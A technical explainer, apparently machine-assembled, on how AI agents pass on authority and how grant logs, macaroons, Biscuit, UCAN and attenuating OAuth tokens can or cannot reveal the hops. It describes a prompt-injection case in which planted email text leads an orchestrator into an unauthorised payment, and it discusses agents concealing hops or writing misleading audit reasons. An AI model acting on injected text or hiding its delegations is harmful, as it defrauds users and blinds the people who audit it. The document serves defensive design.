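# Sub-delegation among AI agents and what a log of authority grants can see

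## Grants, sub-delegation and logs: the background

Sub-delegation means passing on authority that one has received. It has become common among AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. One agent hands part of a job to another, along with the permissions that part needs. Several kinds of digital credential let the first agent do this without contacting any server or the person whose authority it is. A grant log, an append-only and publicly checkable record of grants of authority, would let that person look up what authority exists in their name, but it can hold only the grants that somebody submits. The question is how much of a chain of hand-offs such a log can show, and what would make the rest visible.

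### Why agents pass authority on

An agent affects the world by calling tools, such as a calendar, a payment service or a database. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, sorts the parties to such a call into five layers: the human user; the operator, who configures and deploys the agent; an orchestrator agent, which plans the work; the sub-agents, to which the orchestrator assigns parts of the work; and the tool endpoints, which carry out the final operations.

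An orchestrator may split up a task because a specialised sub-agent has better tools for part of it, such as searching fares, or because several sub-agents can work at once. The agents may belong to different companies. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) takes as its basic case a deployer that delegates a task to an independently operated agent, and describes delegation over several steps and between separate operators as increasingly common.

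A sub-agent needs permission to do its part of a task, and the easiest way to grant it is to share a copy of the orchestrator's own credential. Surapani and colleagues give an example of the risk. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains planted text asking for a payment, and the orchestrator forwards the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify who called it but has no way to detect that a stranger's email prompted the call. If the finance agent had held a read-only credential, the payment would have failed even if the model had attempted it.

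### The running example

Ana gives an agent named Planner authority until Friday to read her calendar, book travel and spend up to $2,000. Planner gives a second agent, Booker, authority to book flights for up to $800. Booker finds a fare and gives a third agent, Payer, authority to make one payment of up to $450 to one airline. A grant log holds one entry, which records Ana's grant to Planner.

| Step | From | To | Authority | In the grant log |
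|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root grant | Ana | Planner | Read calendar, book travel, spend up to $2,000, until Friday | Yes |
| First hop | Planner | Booker | Book flights, up to $800 | No |
| Second hop | Booker | Payer | One payment of up to $450 to one airline | No |

The people and agents are invented, but the mechanisms closely resemble those of existing systems. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists several, including Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which expresses a user's authorisation as signed mandates tied to the contents of a transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which authenticates agents to merchants.

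Ana is the principal, the person or organisation whose authority the agents exercise. Surapani and colleagues call every layer a principal, including the agents, but the narrower sense suits a log meant to inform Ana. In a grant, one party gives another authority to do stated things, and the root grant is the one that starts the chain. Each later sub-delegation is a hop. The delegation chain is the ordered series of hops from the root grant to the agent that finally acts, here Payer. Real workflows can also branch and merge, which makes the record of grants look more like a graph, but one straight chain is enough to raise the difficulty.

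Authority usually takes the form of a token, a piece of computer-checkable data that an agent presents to a service as evidence of what it may do. The issuer, which may be Ana's own software or a service that acts on her instructions, creates the root token. The verifier is the service that checks a token before performing the requested action, such as the payment service that moves the $450. A bearer token works for whoever holds a copy. A holder-bound token works only if the presenter proves that it controls a particular cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

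Attenuation means narrowing authority when passing it on, so that the receiver can do no more than the giver. Booker cannot read Ana's calendar, and Payer cannot pay a hotel. The giver often narrows authority by adding a caveat to the token, which is a condition that must hold when someone uses it, such as "amount at most $450".

Attenuation limits each token separately. If Planner also gave a hotel agent authority to spend up to $1,500, that token and Booker's would each be narrower than Planner's, but together they would permit $2,300 of spending, which exceeds Ana's limit of $2,000. Preventing this requires a party that keeps a running total. The protocol in *Provable Authority* keeps one by reserving capacity against both a per-transaction and an aggregate limit before it issues a credential for the payment.

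### Hashes, codes and signatures

Tokens and logs both rest on three cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output, so the string serves as a fingerprint of the data. A message authentication code is a short code computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the same key can check that the message is unaltered and that a key holder produced the code. A digital signature does a similar job with a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

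The difference between message authentication codes and signatures matters for visibility. Making and checking a message authentication code require the same secret, so anyone who can check one can also forge one. The service that shares the key can rely on such a code, but it proves nothing to an outsider. Signatures can be verified by people outside the service, including someone who reads one in a public log years later.

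### How an append-only log works

A transparency log lets outsiders check that its operator has not deleted or altered a record. It uses a Merkle tree, a structure built entirely from hashes. The log's software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. The operator signs and publishes the root. Changing any entry would change the root, so anyone who has kept an old root can detect the alteration.

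The specification *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, contains a worked example with seven entries, numbered here from 0 to 6:

```
            root
         /         \
      k               l
    /   \           /    \
  g       h       i        j
 / \     / \     / \       |
a   b   c   d   e   f      |
|   |   |   |   |   |      |
0   1   2   3   4   5      6
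```

Suppose that Ana's grant to Planner is entry 3. Its inclusion proof, a short proof that the entry is in the log, is the three hashes c, g and l. The checker hashes the entry to get d, combines c with d to get h, g with h to get k, and k with l to get a root. If that root equals the published one, the entry is in the log. The checker does not need to see the other six entries.

The proof gets smaller relative to the log as the log grows, since doubling the number of entries adds only about one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites a demonstration in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof. The method adds different prefix bytes before hashing an entry and before hashing a pair, which stops anyone from passing off an internal node of the tree as an entry.

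A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log contains the earlier version unchanged. When the log in the example had four entries, its root was k. Someone who kept k needs only l to compute the seven-entry root. If the result matches the log's seven-entry root, the first four entries have not changed.

Both proofs concern the log's operator and do not show whether an entry is true. *Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, warns that people tend to stop after the cryptographic checks and forget to look at the contents. Checking the contents is the job of a monitor, a party that reads the log and looks for entries that should not be there. A monitor has to download every entry at least once, even if it is checking only one person's entries, because the log cannot prove that a search has returned all the matching ones. A monitor that relied on the operator's search service could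 miss an entry it was looking for.

Who can check a log entry depends on what it records. In the log of software modules for the programming language Go, anyone can check that no version of a module appears with two different hashes. No similar mechanical test can show whether someone intended a grant, which is the most important fact about an entry in a grant log. Only Ana knows whether she meant to give Planner $2,000 to spend, so she or a monitor that has her list of genuine grants must check that entry.

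### Certificate Transparency as the model

The best-known working example of public logging is on the web. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a signed statement from an organization called a certification authority. Browsers trust many of these authorities, and any of them can, by mistake or under attack, issue a certificate that the site's owner never asked for. Before public logs, the owner had no systematic way to find out.

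Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs, and anyone else who finds a certificate may submit it too. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate. Browsers can require this timestamp before accepting a certificate, and anyone can later request an inclusion proof to check that the log contains it. Site owners, or monitors working for them, check new entries for certificates they did not expect.

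Laurie and colleagues claim only that the logs let interested parties detect a wrongly issued certificate, not that they prevent one. Responses such as revoking the certificate or dropping the authority from browsers' lists take place outside the logs. Browsers push authorities to log their certificates by rejecting unlogged ones. One known weakness is that a dishonest log could show different versions of itself to different readers, so the 2021 specification, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as experimental, treats each log as a trusted third party. The usual remedy is to have witnesses, independent parties that compare the roots a log publishes, and software for them now exists.

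Laurie and colleagues note that the mechanism could log any kind of data, as long as there is a rule for what may enter. Grants of authority to agents could be logged this way. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes that a user sign each grant and publish it to an append-only log before the agent starts work. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may post and that expires after six months unless renewed. Nelson has described it to an IETF mailing list as an individual submission, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The tenth revision dates from June 2026.

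### Why log grants and not every action

*Right to History* uses the same kind of tree to log everything an agent does at the level of the operating system. For a public log meant to warn Ana, grants are a better unit than actions, for reasons of volume, privacy and timing.

A log of grants can have far fewer entries than a log of actions. Planner may read Ana's calendar forty times in an afternoon under one grant, and a monitor has to read every entry in the log, including everyone else's. Public entries for each action would also expose what Ana is doing. Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide for people who build such logs, lists material that should not be public, such as software packages before their release, and a list of Ana's appointments and payments is much more sensitive. A grant entry reveals at least that authority of a certain kind exists, but it reveals much less than a record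 of her actions. An action is recorded when it happens or later, when the money may already have been spent, but Ana can read the record of a grant while there is still time to revoke it.

The drawback is that a grant log has a narrow scope. The Internet-Draft *draft-kuehlewind-audit-architecture*, another 2026 proposal, holds that auditing agents requires linking intent, delegation, authorisation and execution. A grant log covers one or two of these. Ana can use it to check that Planner may spend her money, but not to find out what Planner bought.

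### Which hand-offs involve a server

Macaroons, Biscuit, UCAN and OAuth token exchange fall into two groups by how visible sub-delegation is. Discussions of agent credentials often treat the four designs as interchangeable because all of them let an agent pass on less authority than it has.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token format of the same name that allows offline delegation, in which the holder makes a narrower token without contacting the issuer or any server. Biscuit, a later token format, and UCAN, in which each holder signs a statement passing authority to the next, also allow this. With any of them, Planner could make Booker's $800 token while disconnected from the network, and Ana's issuer would receive nothing to log. No outside service could learn of the hop until an agent further down the chain presents its token to be checked.

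By contrast, in OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, an authorization server issues the tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a client asks such a server to exchange a token it already has for a new one. In the typical case, which Jones describes in an earlier draft, a service that has received a token trades it for another, perhaps more narrowly scoped, to call a second service behind it. If Planner narrowed its authority in this way, the authorization server would take part in the hop and could record it.

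The original issuer may not know about a token exchange, because when a chain crosses from one organisation to another, the server that performs the exchange may belong to the second organisation. If Booker's operator runs its own authorization server, for example, the hop from Booker to Payer may be recorded there, on a machine that neither Ana nor her issuer has dealt with. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft without IETF endorsement, proposes a way for recipients in such chains to check the earlier hops without relying solely on the issuer of the current token.

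## Macaroons and Biscuit: narrowing a token without naming the next holder

The signature on a macaroon is also the key for the next signature, so a holder can narrow the token offline by adding a condition. Birgisson and colleagues designed the format for cloud services and wanted it to be about as efficient and easy to use as a browser cookie. It is, but the service that checks the token receives a list of conditions with no record of who added them.

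### How the chain of codes works

Macaroons use HMAC, a standard way to build a message authentication code from a hash function. HMAC's output looks random to anyone without the key and can serve as the key for another HMAC.

The service that will later check the token starts the chain by choosing a secret root key and a public identifier, such as a random number, that lets it look up the key again. The first signature is HMAC(root key, identifier). To add a caveat, a holder appends the caveat's text to the token and replaces the signature with HMAC(previous signature, caveat). The token then contains the identifier, the caveats in order, and only the last signature. "Signature" is the paper's word for this value, although it is a message authentication code and not a digital signature.

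Any holder can add a caveat, because doing so requires only the current signature and some text. Removing a caveat would require the previous signature, which the token does not include. A holder could recover it only by working backwards from an HMAC output to its key, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that. Editing or reordering the caveats also fails, because the recomputed chain would end in a different value.

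To check a token, a verifier starts from the root key and repeats every step, so only a party with that key can do it, and any such party could also forge tokens. But an agent in the middle of a chain can use its own token's signature to compute the signature of every token that descends from it, so it could check those tokens or make new ones.

Birgisson and colleagues base the chain's security on nobody being able to forge HMAC's output or learn its key. They credit Adriana López-Alt with full proofs for three versions of the construction.

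### Two hops with a macaroon

A macaroon works only at the service that has its root key, so Planner would probably hold three, one each for Ana's calendar, travel bookings and payments. The payment macaroon is enough to show the chain. The payment service makes it at Ana's request, using root key K, and adds two caveats. Planner and Booker then add five more between them.

```
Payment service
  s0 = HMAC(K,  "grant 7731")
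  s1 = HMAC(s0, "time < Friday 18:00")
  s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= $2,000")          Planner receives s2

Planner
  s3 = HMAC(s2, "merchant type = airline")
  s4 = HMAC(s3, "amount <= $800")            Booker receives s4

Booker
  s5 = HMAC(s4, "merchant = airline 27")
  s6 = HMAC(s5, "amount <= $450")
  s7 = HMAC(s6, "booking = Q4T9")            Payer receives s7
```

Payer asks the payment service to send $430 to airline 27 and presents the identifier, the seven caveats and s7. The service looks up K, computes s0 to s7 and compares its s7 with Payer's. It then tests every caveat against the request. All three of the token's limits on the amount must hold, so adding "amount <= $5,000" at the end would not have raised Payer's limit. The last caveat stands in for "one payment" because a caveat cannot count its own uses. The service must therefore remember which bookings it has already paid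 for.

Narrowing the token restricts only the agent that receives the narrowed copy. Booker still has s4 and can spend up to $800 at any airline, and if Booker sends s4 to Payer as well, Payer can do the same.

If Booker had not existed, and Planner had added all five caveats itself and given the token straight to Payer, the inputs to HMAC would be the same, so s7 would be the same string. The payment service would receive an identical token whether there had been one hop or two. If it kept a record of the original grant, it could pick out its own two caveats, but it could not tell which agent had added each of the other five.

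A diagram in the macaroons paper brackets a token's six caveats into those that a storage service added and those that a forum service added later. The brackets are there for the reader, and they make it easy to overlook that the token itself has no mark where one party stopped and the next began. It lists the six conditions in a row, including two different expiry times.

The number of caveats also does not show how many times the token was passed on. Birgisson and colleagues suggest combining several conditions under a single signature to save computation, so Planner could have written its two caveats as one. Booker could have copied its token to Payer without adding a caveat.

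A giver can choose to name the next holder. Birgisson and colleagues describe a caveat that requires each request to include a message signed with a particular private key. A caveat for Booker's key would make the token holder-bound, and Payer could not use it unless Booker signed Payer's requests or gave Payer the key. Naming the holder is optional in macaroons, whereas UCAN tokens routinely name each holder.

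In the 2014 tests, on a 2.33 GHz server, one HMAC took about 3 microseconds, and a Python prototype took 55 microseconds to add a caveat and 96 to verify a token. At those speeds, an orchestrator could make a new token for every call its sub-agents place, but reporting each token to a server would take far longer than making it.

### Third-party caveats and discharges

The verifier can check a limit on amount or time by itself, but other conditions depend on facts that only someone else knows, such as whether a certain user has logged in. For these, Birgisson and colleagues introduced third-party caveats, which the holder must satisfy by obtaining a proof from a named outside service. The proof, called a discharge macaroon, is itself a macaroon.

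Suppose Planner wants Ana to approve the trip before anyone pays for it, and Ana uses an approval service for such decisions. Planner starts from s4, the signature on the $800 token.

1. Planner picks a fresh random key, r. It encrypts r together with the condition "Ana has approved trip 12" so that only the approval service can read them. The result is the caveat identifier, C.
2. Planner encrypts r a second time, with s4 as the encryption key. The result is V. The payment service can decrypt V later, because it can recompute s4.
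3. Planner adds V and C to the token as a caveat. The new signature is t5 = HMAC(s4, V and C). Planner sends this token to Booker.
4. Booker sends C to the approval service, which decrypts it, finds r and the condition, and asks Ana.
5. If Ana agrees, the approval service creates the discharge macaroon, with r as its root key and C as its identifier: d0 = HMAC(r, C). It can add caveats of its own, such as a short time limit: d1 = HMAC(d0, "time < 15:00"). It sends the discharge to Booker.
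6. Booker replaces d1 with a hash of d1 and t5 together, and sends the token and the altered discharge to the payment service with its request.
7. The payment service recomputes the token's chain. At the third-party caveat it uses s4 to decrypt V and obtain r, which lets it recompute d0, d1 and the final hash.

Step 6 binds the discharge to the token, so the discharge works only with the token whose signature went into the hash. Without this step, a fraudulent website that tricked Booker into sending a request could keep the discharge and use it with a token of its own that contained the same caveat. In the implementation that Birgisson and colleagues suggest, the hash covers only the two signatures, not the details of the request, so whoever holds the bound pair can reuse it for any payment the caveats allow until the discharge expires.

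The approval service learns the condition, the key r, when and from where the request arrived, and whatever the requester had to show to satisfy the condition. It never receives the token, so it does not learn that the limit is $800 or that the money is for an airline. If Planner asks the approval service to create C instead of doing the encryption itself, the service also learns that Planner is setting a condition.

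The payment service learns that the condition held but cannot read it. In the paper's prototype, which used this method to check a user's login, the storage service did not learn who the user was or which service had vouched for them. The check added about 3 milliseconds to each image request.

A discharge can help someone trace a chain of hops, because the caveat requires somebody to contact the discharging service before using the token, and that service could log the request. But the agent that requests the discharge may not be the one that uses the token. Booker can fetch the discharge and, before binding it, pass it to Payer along with a narrower token. The approval service would then have dealt with Booker and the payment service with Payer, and neither would have seen the hop between them.

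Even the evidence of outside checks can be incomplete by design. A discharging service may rely on another service, for example to confirm someone's date of birth, and Birgisson and colleagues recommend omitting the second service's proof from the discharge to protect the person's privacy. The "third party" may also be a browser window or a hardware device on the user's desk, in which case satisfying the caveat involves no remote server.

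### Biscuit: the same effect with public keys

Birgisson and colleagues also outlined macaroons built on public keys, in which each holder certifies a new key pair and gives the private key to the next holder. They thought the computation required might be prohibitive. With the RSA keys in their tests, one processor core could make at most 18 key pairs a second. Biscuit follows nearly the same pattern with Ed25519, a newer signature scheme whose keys are much faster to make.

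The hosting company Clever Cloud developed Biscuit to manage access to its own systems and announced its release, after two years of work, in *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021). The project now belongs to the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source organisation, which lists version 6.0.0, from June 2025, as Biscuit's latest major release.

A Biscuit token is a series of blocks. The first, the authority block, states the rights the issuer grants, and later blocks add checks that a request must pass. The Biscuit specification defines how signatures link the blocks. The issuer has a long-term key pair, here P0 (public) and S0 (private). The chain for Ana's grant is as follows, omitting the signature algorithm label.

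```
Issuer makes a fresh pair P1, S1
  sig0 = sign(S0, [Ana's grant to Planner] + P1)
                                Planner receives block 0 and S1

Planner makes a fresh pair P2, S2
  sig1 = sign(S1, [flights only, amount <= $800] + P2)
                                Booker receives blocks 0-1 and S2

Booker makes a fresh pair P3, S3
  sig2 = sign(S2, [airline 27, amount <= $450, one booking] + P3)
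                                Payer receives blocks 0-2 and S3
```

The token always carries the private key that matches the public key in its last block, so any holder can sign one more block. The holder puts a new public key in that block and replaces the token's old private key with the new one. Payer has S3 but not S2, so it cannot cut off Booker's block and present the rest. The verifier checks sig0 with P0, finds P1 in block 0 and uses it to check sig1, and continues this way to the last block. It then checks that the private key in the token matches the last public key.

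Because P0 is public, Ana's calendar, her travel agent, the payment service and any outsider can all check the same token. A log could publish the blocks and their signatures without the final private key, so that readers could verify the chain but not use the token.

Blocks contain small programs in Datalog, a logic language built from facts and rules. Planner's limit might read `check if amount($a), $a <= 800`, and the payment service supplies the amount as a fact when the request arrives. A block can also contain facts, so Booker could try to give itself extra rights by adding one, a risk that macaroons do not have. The specification prevents this by limiting which facts each check can use. By default, the verifier's own rules use only facts from the authority block and the verifier, not those added by later holders.

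P2 does not identify Booker, even though the chain of public keys looks like a list of holders. Planner generated both P2 and its private key without Booker's involvement, and the specification intends these keys to be discarded after use. Planner could also append two consecutive blocks itself, and nothing would distinguish them from blocks that two agents had added. The table compares four ways Payer might end up with a token.

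| What the agents do | Hops | Caveats added to a macaroon | Blocks added to a Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner narrows the token for Booker, who narrows it for Payer | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Planner does all the narrowing, in two steps, and gives the token to Payer | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Planner narrows the token for Booker, who gives Payer a copy | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Planner gives Booker a copy, and Booker gives Payer a copy | 2 | 0 | 0 |

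Each block also has an optional text field for notes, where Planner could write "for Booker". Nothing would stop it from writing another name.

### Sealing, outside signatures and revocation

A holder can seal a Biscuit token by signing the final block with the last private key and replacing that key in the token with the signature. Nobody can then add further blocks. A sealed token is still a bearer token, so Payer could give a copy to a fourth agent, which would have the same authority under it as Payer. Sealing prevents later holders from narrowing the token, which may be the one thing a careful agent would want to do before passing it on.

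Biscuit's counterpart to the discharge macaroon is the third-party block, which an outside party signs with its own long-term key. The holder sends a request that contains only what ties the block to this token. The outside party returns a signed block without having seen the token, and the holder appends it. According to *Struct biscuit_auth::Biscuit*, part of the documentation for the Rust library biscuit-auth, software that checks the token can then trust that the contents came from the owner of the named key. In a December 2024 copy of the specification, the outside signature covers the block's contents and the last throwaway public key. The code of biscuit-auth 6.0.0 ties it to the previous block's signature. Both versions are meant to prevent anyone from moving the block to another token.

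Booker's operator could use such a block to sign its name to a hop in a way anybody could verify. The format does not require the block, and an agent that wanted to hide a hop would leave it out.

Biscuit also gives every block a revocation identifier, which is the block's signature. Since each block contains a random key, two tokens with the same contents have different identifiers. A verifier can refuse any token that contains an identifier on its revocation list. Refusing sig1 would stop Booker's token and every token made from it, but Planner's own token would still work.

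Ana can cancel the whole grant because her issuer made sig0 and knows it. To stop only Booker, she would need sig1, which Planner created offline and never sent to her. She may not know that Booker exists. Unless Planner reports the delegation or a verifier passes on the identifiers it has seen, she has to revoke everything or wait for the token to expire. Macaroons have the same problem. The payment service could refuse any chain that passes through s4, but someone would first have to tell it which value to refuse.

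### The Agent Identity Protocol

Developers of agent systems have begun to build on both formats. Prakash (2026) notes in *AIP* that a Google DeepMind proposal from the same year bases its tokens for delegation between agents on macaroons but includes no protocol or implementation. His own Agent Identity Protocol uses Biscuit and has working code in Python and Rust. He published it alone in March 2026 and ran all the tests himself.

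The protocol keeps Biscuit's signatures and specifies what goes into the blocks. The authority block identifies whoever starts the chain and sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum depth, which is 3 unless the issuer changes it. For every sub-delegation, the delegator appends a block that names both the delegator and the recipient, narrows the permissions and states a reason. When the work is finished, the last agent may add a completion block with a hash of the result and the cost, which are self-reported unless someone else countersigns them. For a single hop, the protocol offers a simpler format, a JSON Web Token, which is a signed set of data fields that a holder cannot narrow.

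In Ana's case, the payment service would receive a token that, unlike an ordinary macaroon or Biscuit, names Planner, Booker and Payer. How far the service could trust those names depends on who signed the blocks. Prakash writes that each agent signs its delegation block with its own key. Under the Biscuit specification, however, the throwaway key signs an ordinary block, and only a third-party block carries a signature from a key outside the token. In Prakash's worked example, the server fetches only the root public key to verify all the signatures, which fits ordinary blocks. If the software uses ordinary blocks, the names are text that some holder entered, so Booker could append a block stating that Planner had delegated to Payer, and every signature would still verify.

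Prakash measured the overhead on one laptop-class processor, an Apple M3 Max. He verified tokens with up to five delegation blocks, testing each size 100 times with both versions of the software.

| Delegation blocks | Size, Python (bytes) | Size, Rust (bytes) | Verification, Python (ms) | Verification, Rust (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 444 | 520 | 0.110 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 832 | 940 | 0.178 | 0.292 |
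| 2 | 1,172 | 1,316 | 0.248 | 0.403 |
| 3 | 1,512 | 1,696 | 0.315 | 0.516 |
| 4 | 1,856 | 2,072 | 0.379 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 2,196 | 2,448 | 0.447 | 0.745 |

Prakash says a token grows by 340 to 380 bytes per block. His measurements match this except for the first block, which added 388 bytes in Python and 420 in Rust. Ana's chain, with two delegation blocks, would be about 1.2 or 1.3 kilobytes and take well under half a millisecond to verify. The Rust version verifies more slowly, which Prakash attributes to a more thorough evaluation of the Datalog rules.

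Prakash also ran an orchestrator and a specialist agent ten times on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. Creating, narrowing and verifying the tokens took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of a total of 2,749, or 0.086 per cent. He acknowledges that the tests did not include traffic between data centres or a sustained load, but this share is so small that speed is unlikely to be the obstacle to carrying a chain inside a token.

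The security tests provide weaker evidence. Prakash ran six kinds of attack 100 times each against the protocol, unsigned requests, and ordinary JSON Web Tokens. The attacks were using a tool outside the granted scope, delegating beyond the maximum depth, presenting an expired token, verifying with the wrong key, leaving the reason for a delegation empty, and changing one character of the token. The protocol rejected all 600 attempts, the unsigned setup rejected none, and the JSON Web Tokens stopped four of the six kinds.

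Each kind repeats a single rule violation, so the result is closer to passing six checks than to defeating 600 attackers. JSON Web Tokens missed two kinds, excess depth and an empty reason, which both concern fields that those tokens don't have.

Those two tests are also the most relevant to hidden hops, but they cover only an agent that follows the format badly. Prakash calls the empty reason "audit evasion", but an agent that wanted to mislead an auditor could write any plausible sentence in the field. The depth limit counts delegation blocks. With a limit of 1, Planner's block for Booker is the only one allowed, so the verifier rejects the token if Booker adds another. If Booker sends Payer its own token unchanged, the count stays at 1 and the last name in the token is still Booker's. Prakash recommends tokens that last less than an hour, which limits how long Payer could use the copy,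 and leaves the rest to protections in the network connection.

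## UCAN and signed delegation chains: each hop names its holder

In certificate-style delegation, every agent has its own key pair. Planner signs a statement that Booker's public key may spend up to $800, and Booker needs the matching private key to use that authority or pass some of it on. Each hop therefore produces a signed record of which key gave authority and which key received it. An ordinary Biscuit block, by contrast, can name the next holder but cannot prove that the name is correct.

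The approach comes from SPKI/SDSI, a 1990s design that attached permissions directly to public keys. Ellison, Frantz and colleagues described it in *SPKI Certificate Theory* (1999). UCAN and several 2026 proposals for AI agents apply the approach to chains like Ana's. The payment service can then see the keys between Ana and Payer, but only once Payer asks to pay.

### Delegation and invocation in UCAN

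UCAN stands for User-Controlled Authorization Network. In an early version of the specification, Zelenka, Holmgren and colleagues compare it to a cinema ticket, which you can give to a friend without telling the theatre. Unlike the ticket, a UCAN delegation names its recipient.

The first release candidate of version 1.0 of UCAN's delegation specification has six main fields:

- The issuer gives the authority and signs the delegation.
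- The audience receives the authority.
- The subject is the party whose authority the whole chain passes on. In the example it is always Ana.
- The command is a path such as `/pay`, which also covers anything nested under it, such as `/pay/airline`.
- The policy is a list of conditions on the details of the eventual request. `["<=", ".amount", 800]` limits the amount to $800.
- The expiry is a time, or an explicit null if the delegation never expires.

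UCAN identifies each party by a decentralized identifier, a string that software can resolve to one or more public keys. The simplest kind contains the public key itself.

To use its authority, an agent signs a separate message called an invocation, which contains the details of the request and refers to the delegations that justify it. Ana's payment chain, with a few minor fields omitted, would look like this:

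```
Delegation 1, signed with Ana's key
  issuer: Ana       audience: Planner    subject: Ana
  command: /pay     policy: amount <= 2000
  expiry: Friday 18:00

Delegation 2, signed with Planner's key
  issuer: Planner   audience: Booker     subject: Ana
  command: /pay/airline     policy: amount <= 800
  expiry: Friday 18:00

Delegation 3, signed with Booker's key
  issuer: Booker    audience: Payer      subject: Ana
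  command: /pay/airline
  policy: amount <= 450, merchant = airline 27, booking = Q4T9
  expiry: Thursday 12:00

Invocation, signed with Payer's key
  issuer: Payer     subject: Ana         command: /pay/airline
  arguments: amount 430, merchant airline 27, booking Q4T9
  proofs: delegations 1, 2 and 3
```

The payment service checks the chain from the end:

1. It verifies Payer's signature on the invocation and confirms that delegation 3 names Payer as its audience.
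2. It verifies Booker's signature on delegation 3 and confirms that delegation 2 names Booker. It does the same for Planner and delegation 1.
3. Delegation 1 comes from Ana, who is also the subject, so the chain ends there. The service must know independently that Ana's key controls the account, because nothing in the chain can prove it.
4. It checks that every delegation is currently valid. The chain as a whole expires on Thursday at noon, when its shortest-lived delegation does.
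5. It checks the command and tests the arguments against the policies. A payment of $430 is within all three limits.

As with macaroons, a looser limit in delegation 3 wouldn't help Payer, because the payment must still satisfy Planner's limit. Booker also can't forge a delegation from Planner to Payer, because it doesn't have Planner's private key.

The names are still only names of keys. Planner could generate a new key pair and delegate to it as if it were another agent, and the chain would show a hop between two apparent parties. One name can also cover many machines. If Booker is a company whose identifier covers the keys of two hundred machines, the chain names the company but does not limit the authority to any one machine. To name a specific key, the giver has to use an identifier that contains that key.

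UCAN also allows a powerline, a delegation whose subject is null. It passes on whatever authority the giver receives from anyone, including in the future. In the specification's example, a person signs one powerline each for a phone, a tablet and a laptop. When an email server later authorises that person to send messages, the tablet can send them straight away.

A powerline lets an agent pass on authority it has not yet received. Suppose Booker signs one for Payer on Monday, and Planner gives Booker authority to book hotels on Tuesday. Payer can now book hotels too, without a new delegation from Booker. Even a log that contained every delegation would show Monday's hop without a subject, so a monitor would have to work out which later grants relied on it. The giver can limit a powerline's command, policy and duration, and a powerline cannot start a chain.

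### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes adding signed chains to OAuth. An authorization server issues the root token, and each holder can then derive narrower tokens offline. Niyikiza works at Tenuo, which has written a reference implementation. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft without IETF endorsement, and as of October its latest revision was from June 2026. When announcing it on the OAuth working group's mailing list, Niyikiza asked whether the group considered the problem in scope.

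Each token lists the tools its holder may call and the values each tool's arguments may take. Ana's chain would consist of three tokens:

| | Planner's token | Booker's token | Payer's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Ana's issuer | Planner | Booker |
| Holder's key | Planner | Booker | Payer |
| Depth, and maximum depth | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Hash of parent | None | Hash of Planner's token | Hash of Booker's token |
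| Payment amount | Up to $2,000 | Up to $800 | Up to $450 |
| Merchant | Any | Three listed airlines | Airline 27 |
| Booking | Any | Any | Q4T9 |
| Expiry | Friday 18:00 | Friday 18:00 | Thursday 12:00 |

The payment service must reject a chain that breaks any of six rules, which Niyikiza calls invariants:

1. Only the holder of a parent token can sign its child. The verifier checks the child's signature with the key that the parent names.
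2. The child's depth is exactly one more than the parent's and no greater than the maximum, and the child cannot raise the maximum.
3. The child cannot expire later than the parent.
4. The child cannot permit any tool or argument value that the parent does not permit.
5. The child contains a hash of the parent.
6. The agent that presents the last token must prove that it controls the key named in it.

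Unlike UCAN's policies, the fourth rule requires a verifier to compare each token's limits with those of its parent as well as with the request. If Booker gave Payer a token for up to $5,000, the payment service would reject even a $430 payment, because the chain itself would be invalid.

To make this comparison mechanical, the draft defines a short list of constraint types, such as an exact value, a numerical range and a list of allowed values, with fixed rules for when one is at least as strict as another. A verifier refuses any type it does not recognise, and it also refuses some substitutions outright. For example, if Booker's token lists three allowed airlines, Payer's cannot use the constraint "any airline except airline 12", since that would let in airlines not on the list.

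Whoever writes the root token has to plan ahead, because once a token restricts any argument of a tool, it must list every argument that a call will contain, and every child must keep exactly the same list. In the table, Ana's issuer includes "booking" with any value allowed so that Booker can later restrict it. With a macaroon, Booker could have added a condition on the booking without this preparation, as long as the payment service understood the condition.

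Niyikiza calls the fourth rule the novel part of the design and says formal verification is in progress. An automated search of cases with up to eight constraints and eight values found no counterexample. Such searches often catch design errors, but they cannot rule out errors in larger cases or in other people's implementations.

### The parent hash and the substitution attack

Signatures alone are not enough when one agent holds several similar tokens. Suppose Ana authorises a second trip, and the authority for it also passes through Planner to Booker. Booker now has two tokens with the same limits, one for each trip, and derives Payer's token from the one for the first trip.

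Without the fifth rule, Payer could present its token with the second trip's tokens as its ancestors, because Booker's key signed the token, its depth is right, and it expires no later and permits no more than its new parent. The payment would be no larger, but it would count towards the wrong trip. If Ana had cancelled the first trip, or had approved only the second, Payer could get around her decision this way.

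The parent hash in Payer's token prevents the switch. It is the SHA-256 hash of the signed content of Booker's first token, so substituting the second token would produce a different hash and the payment service would reject the chain.

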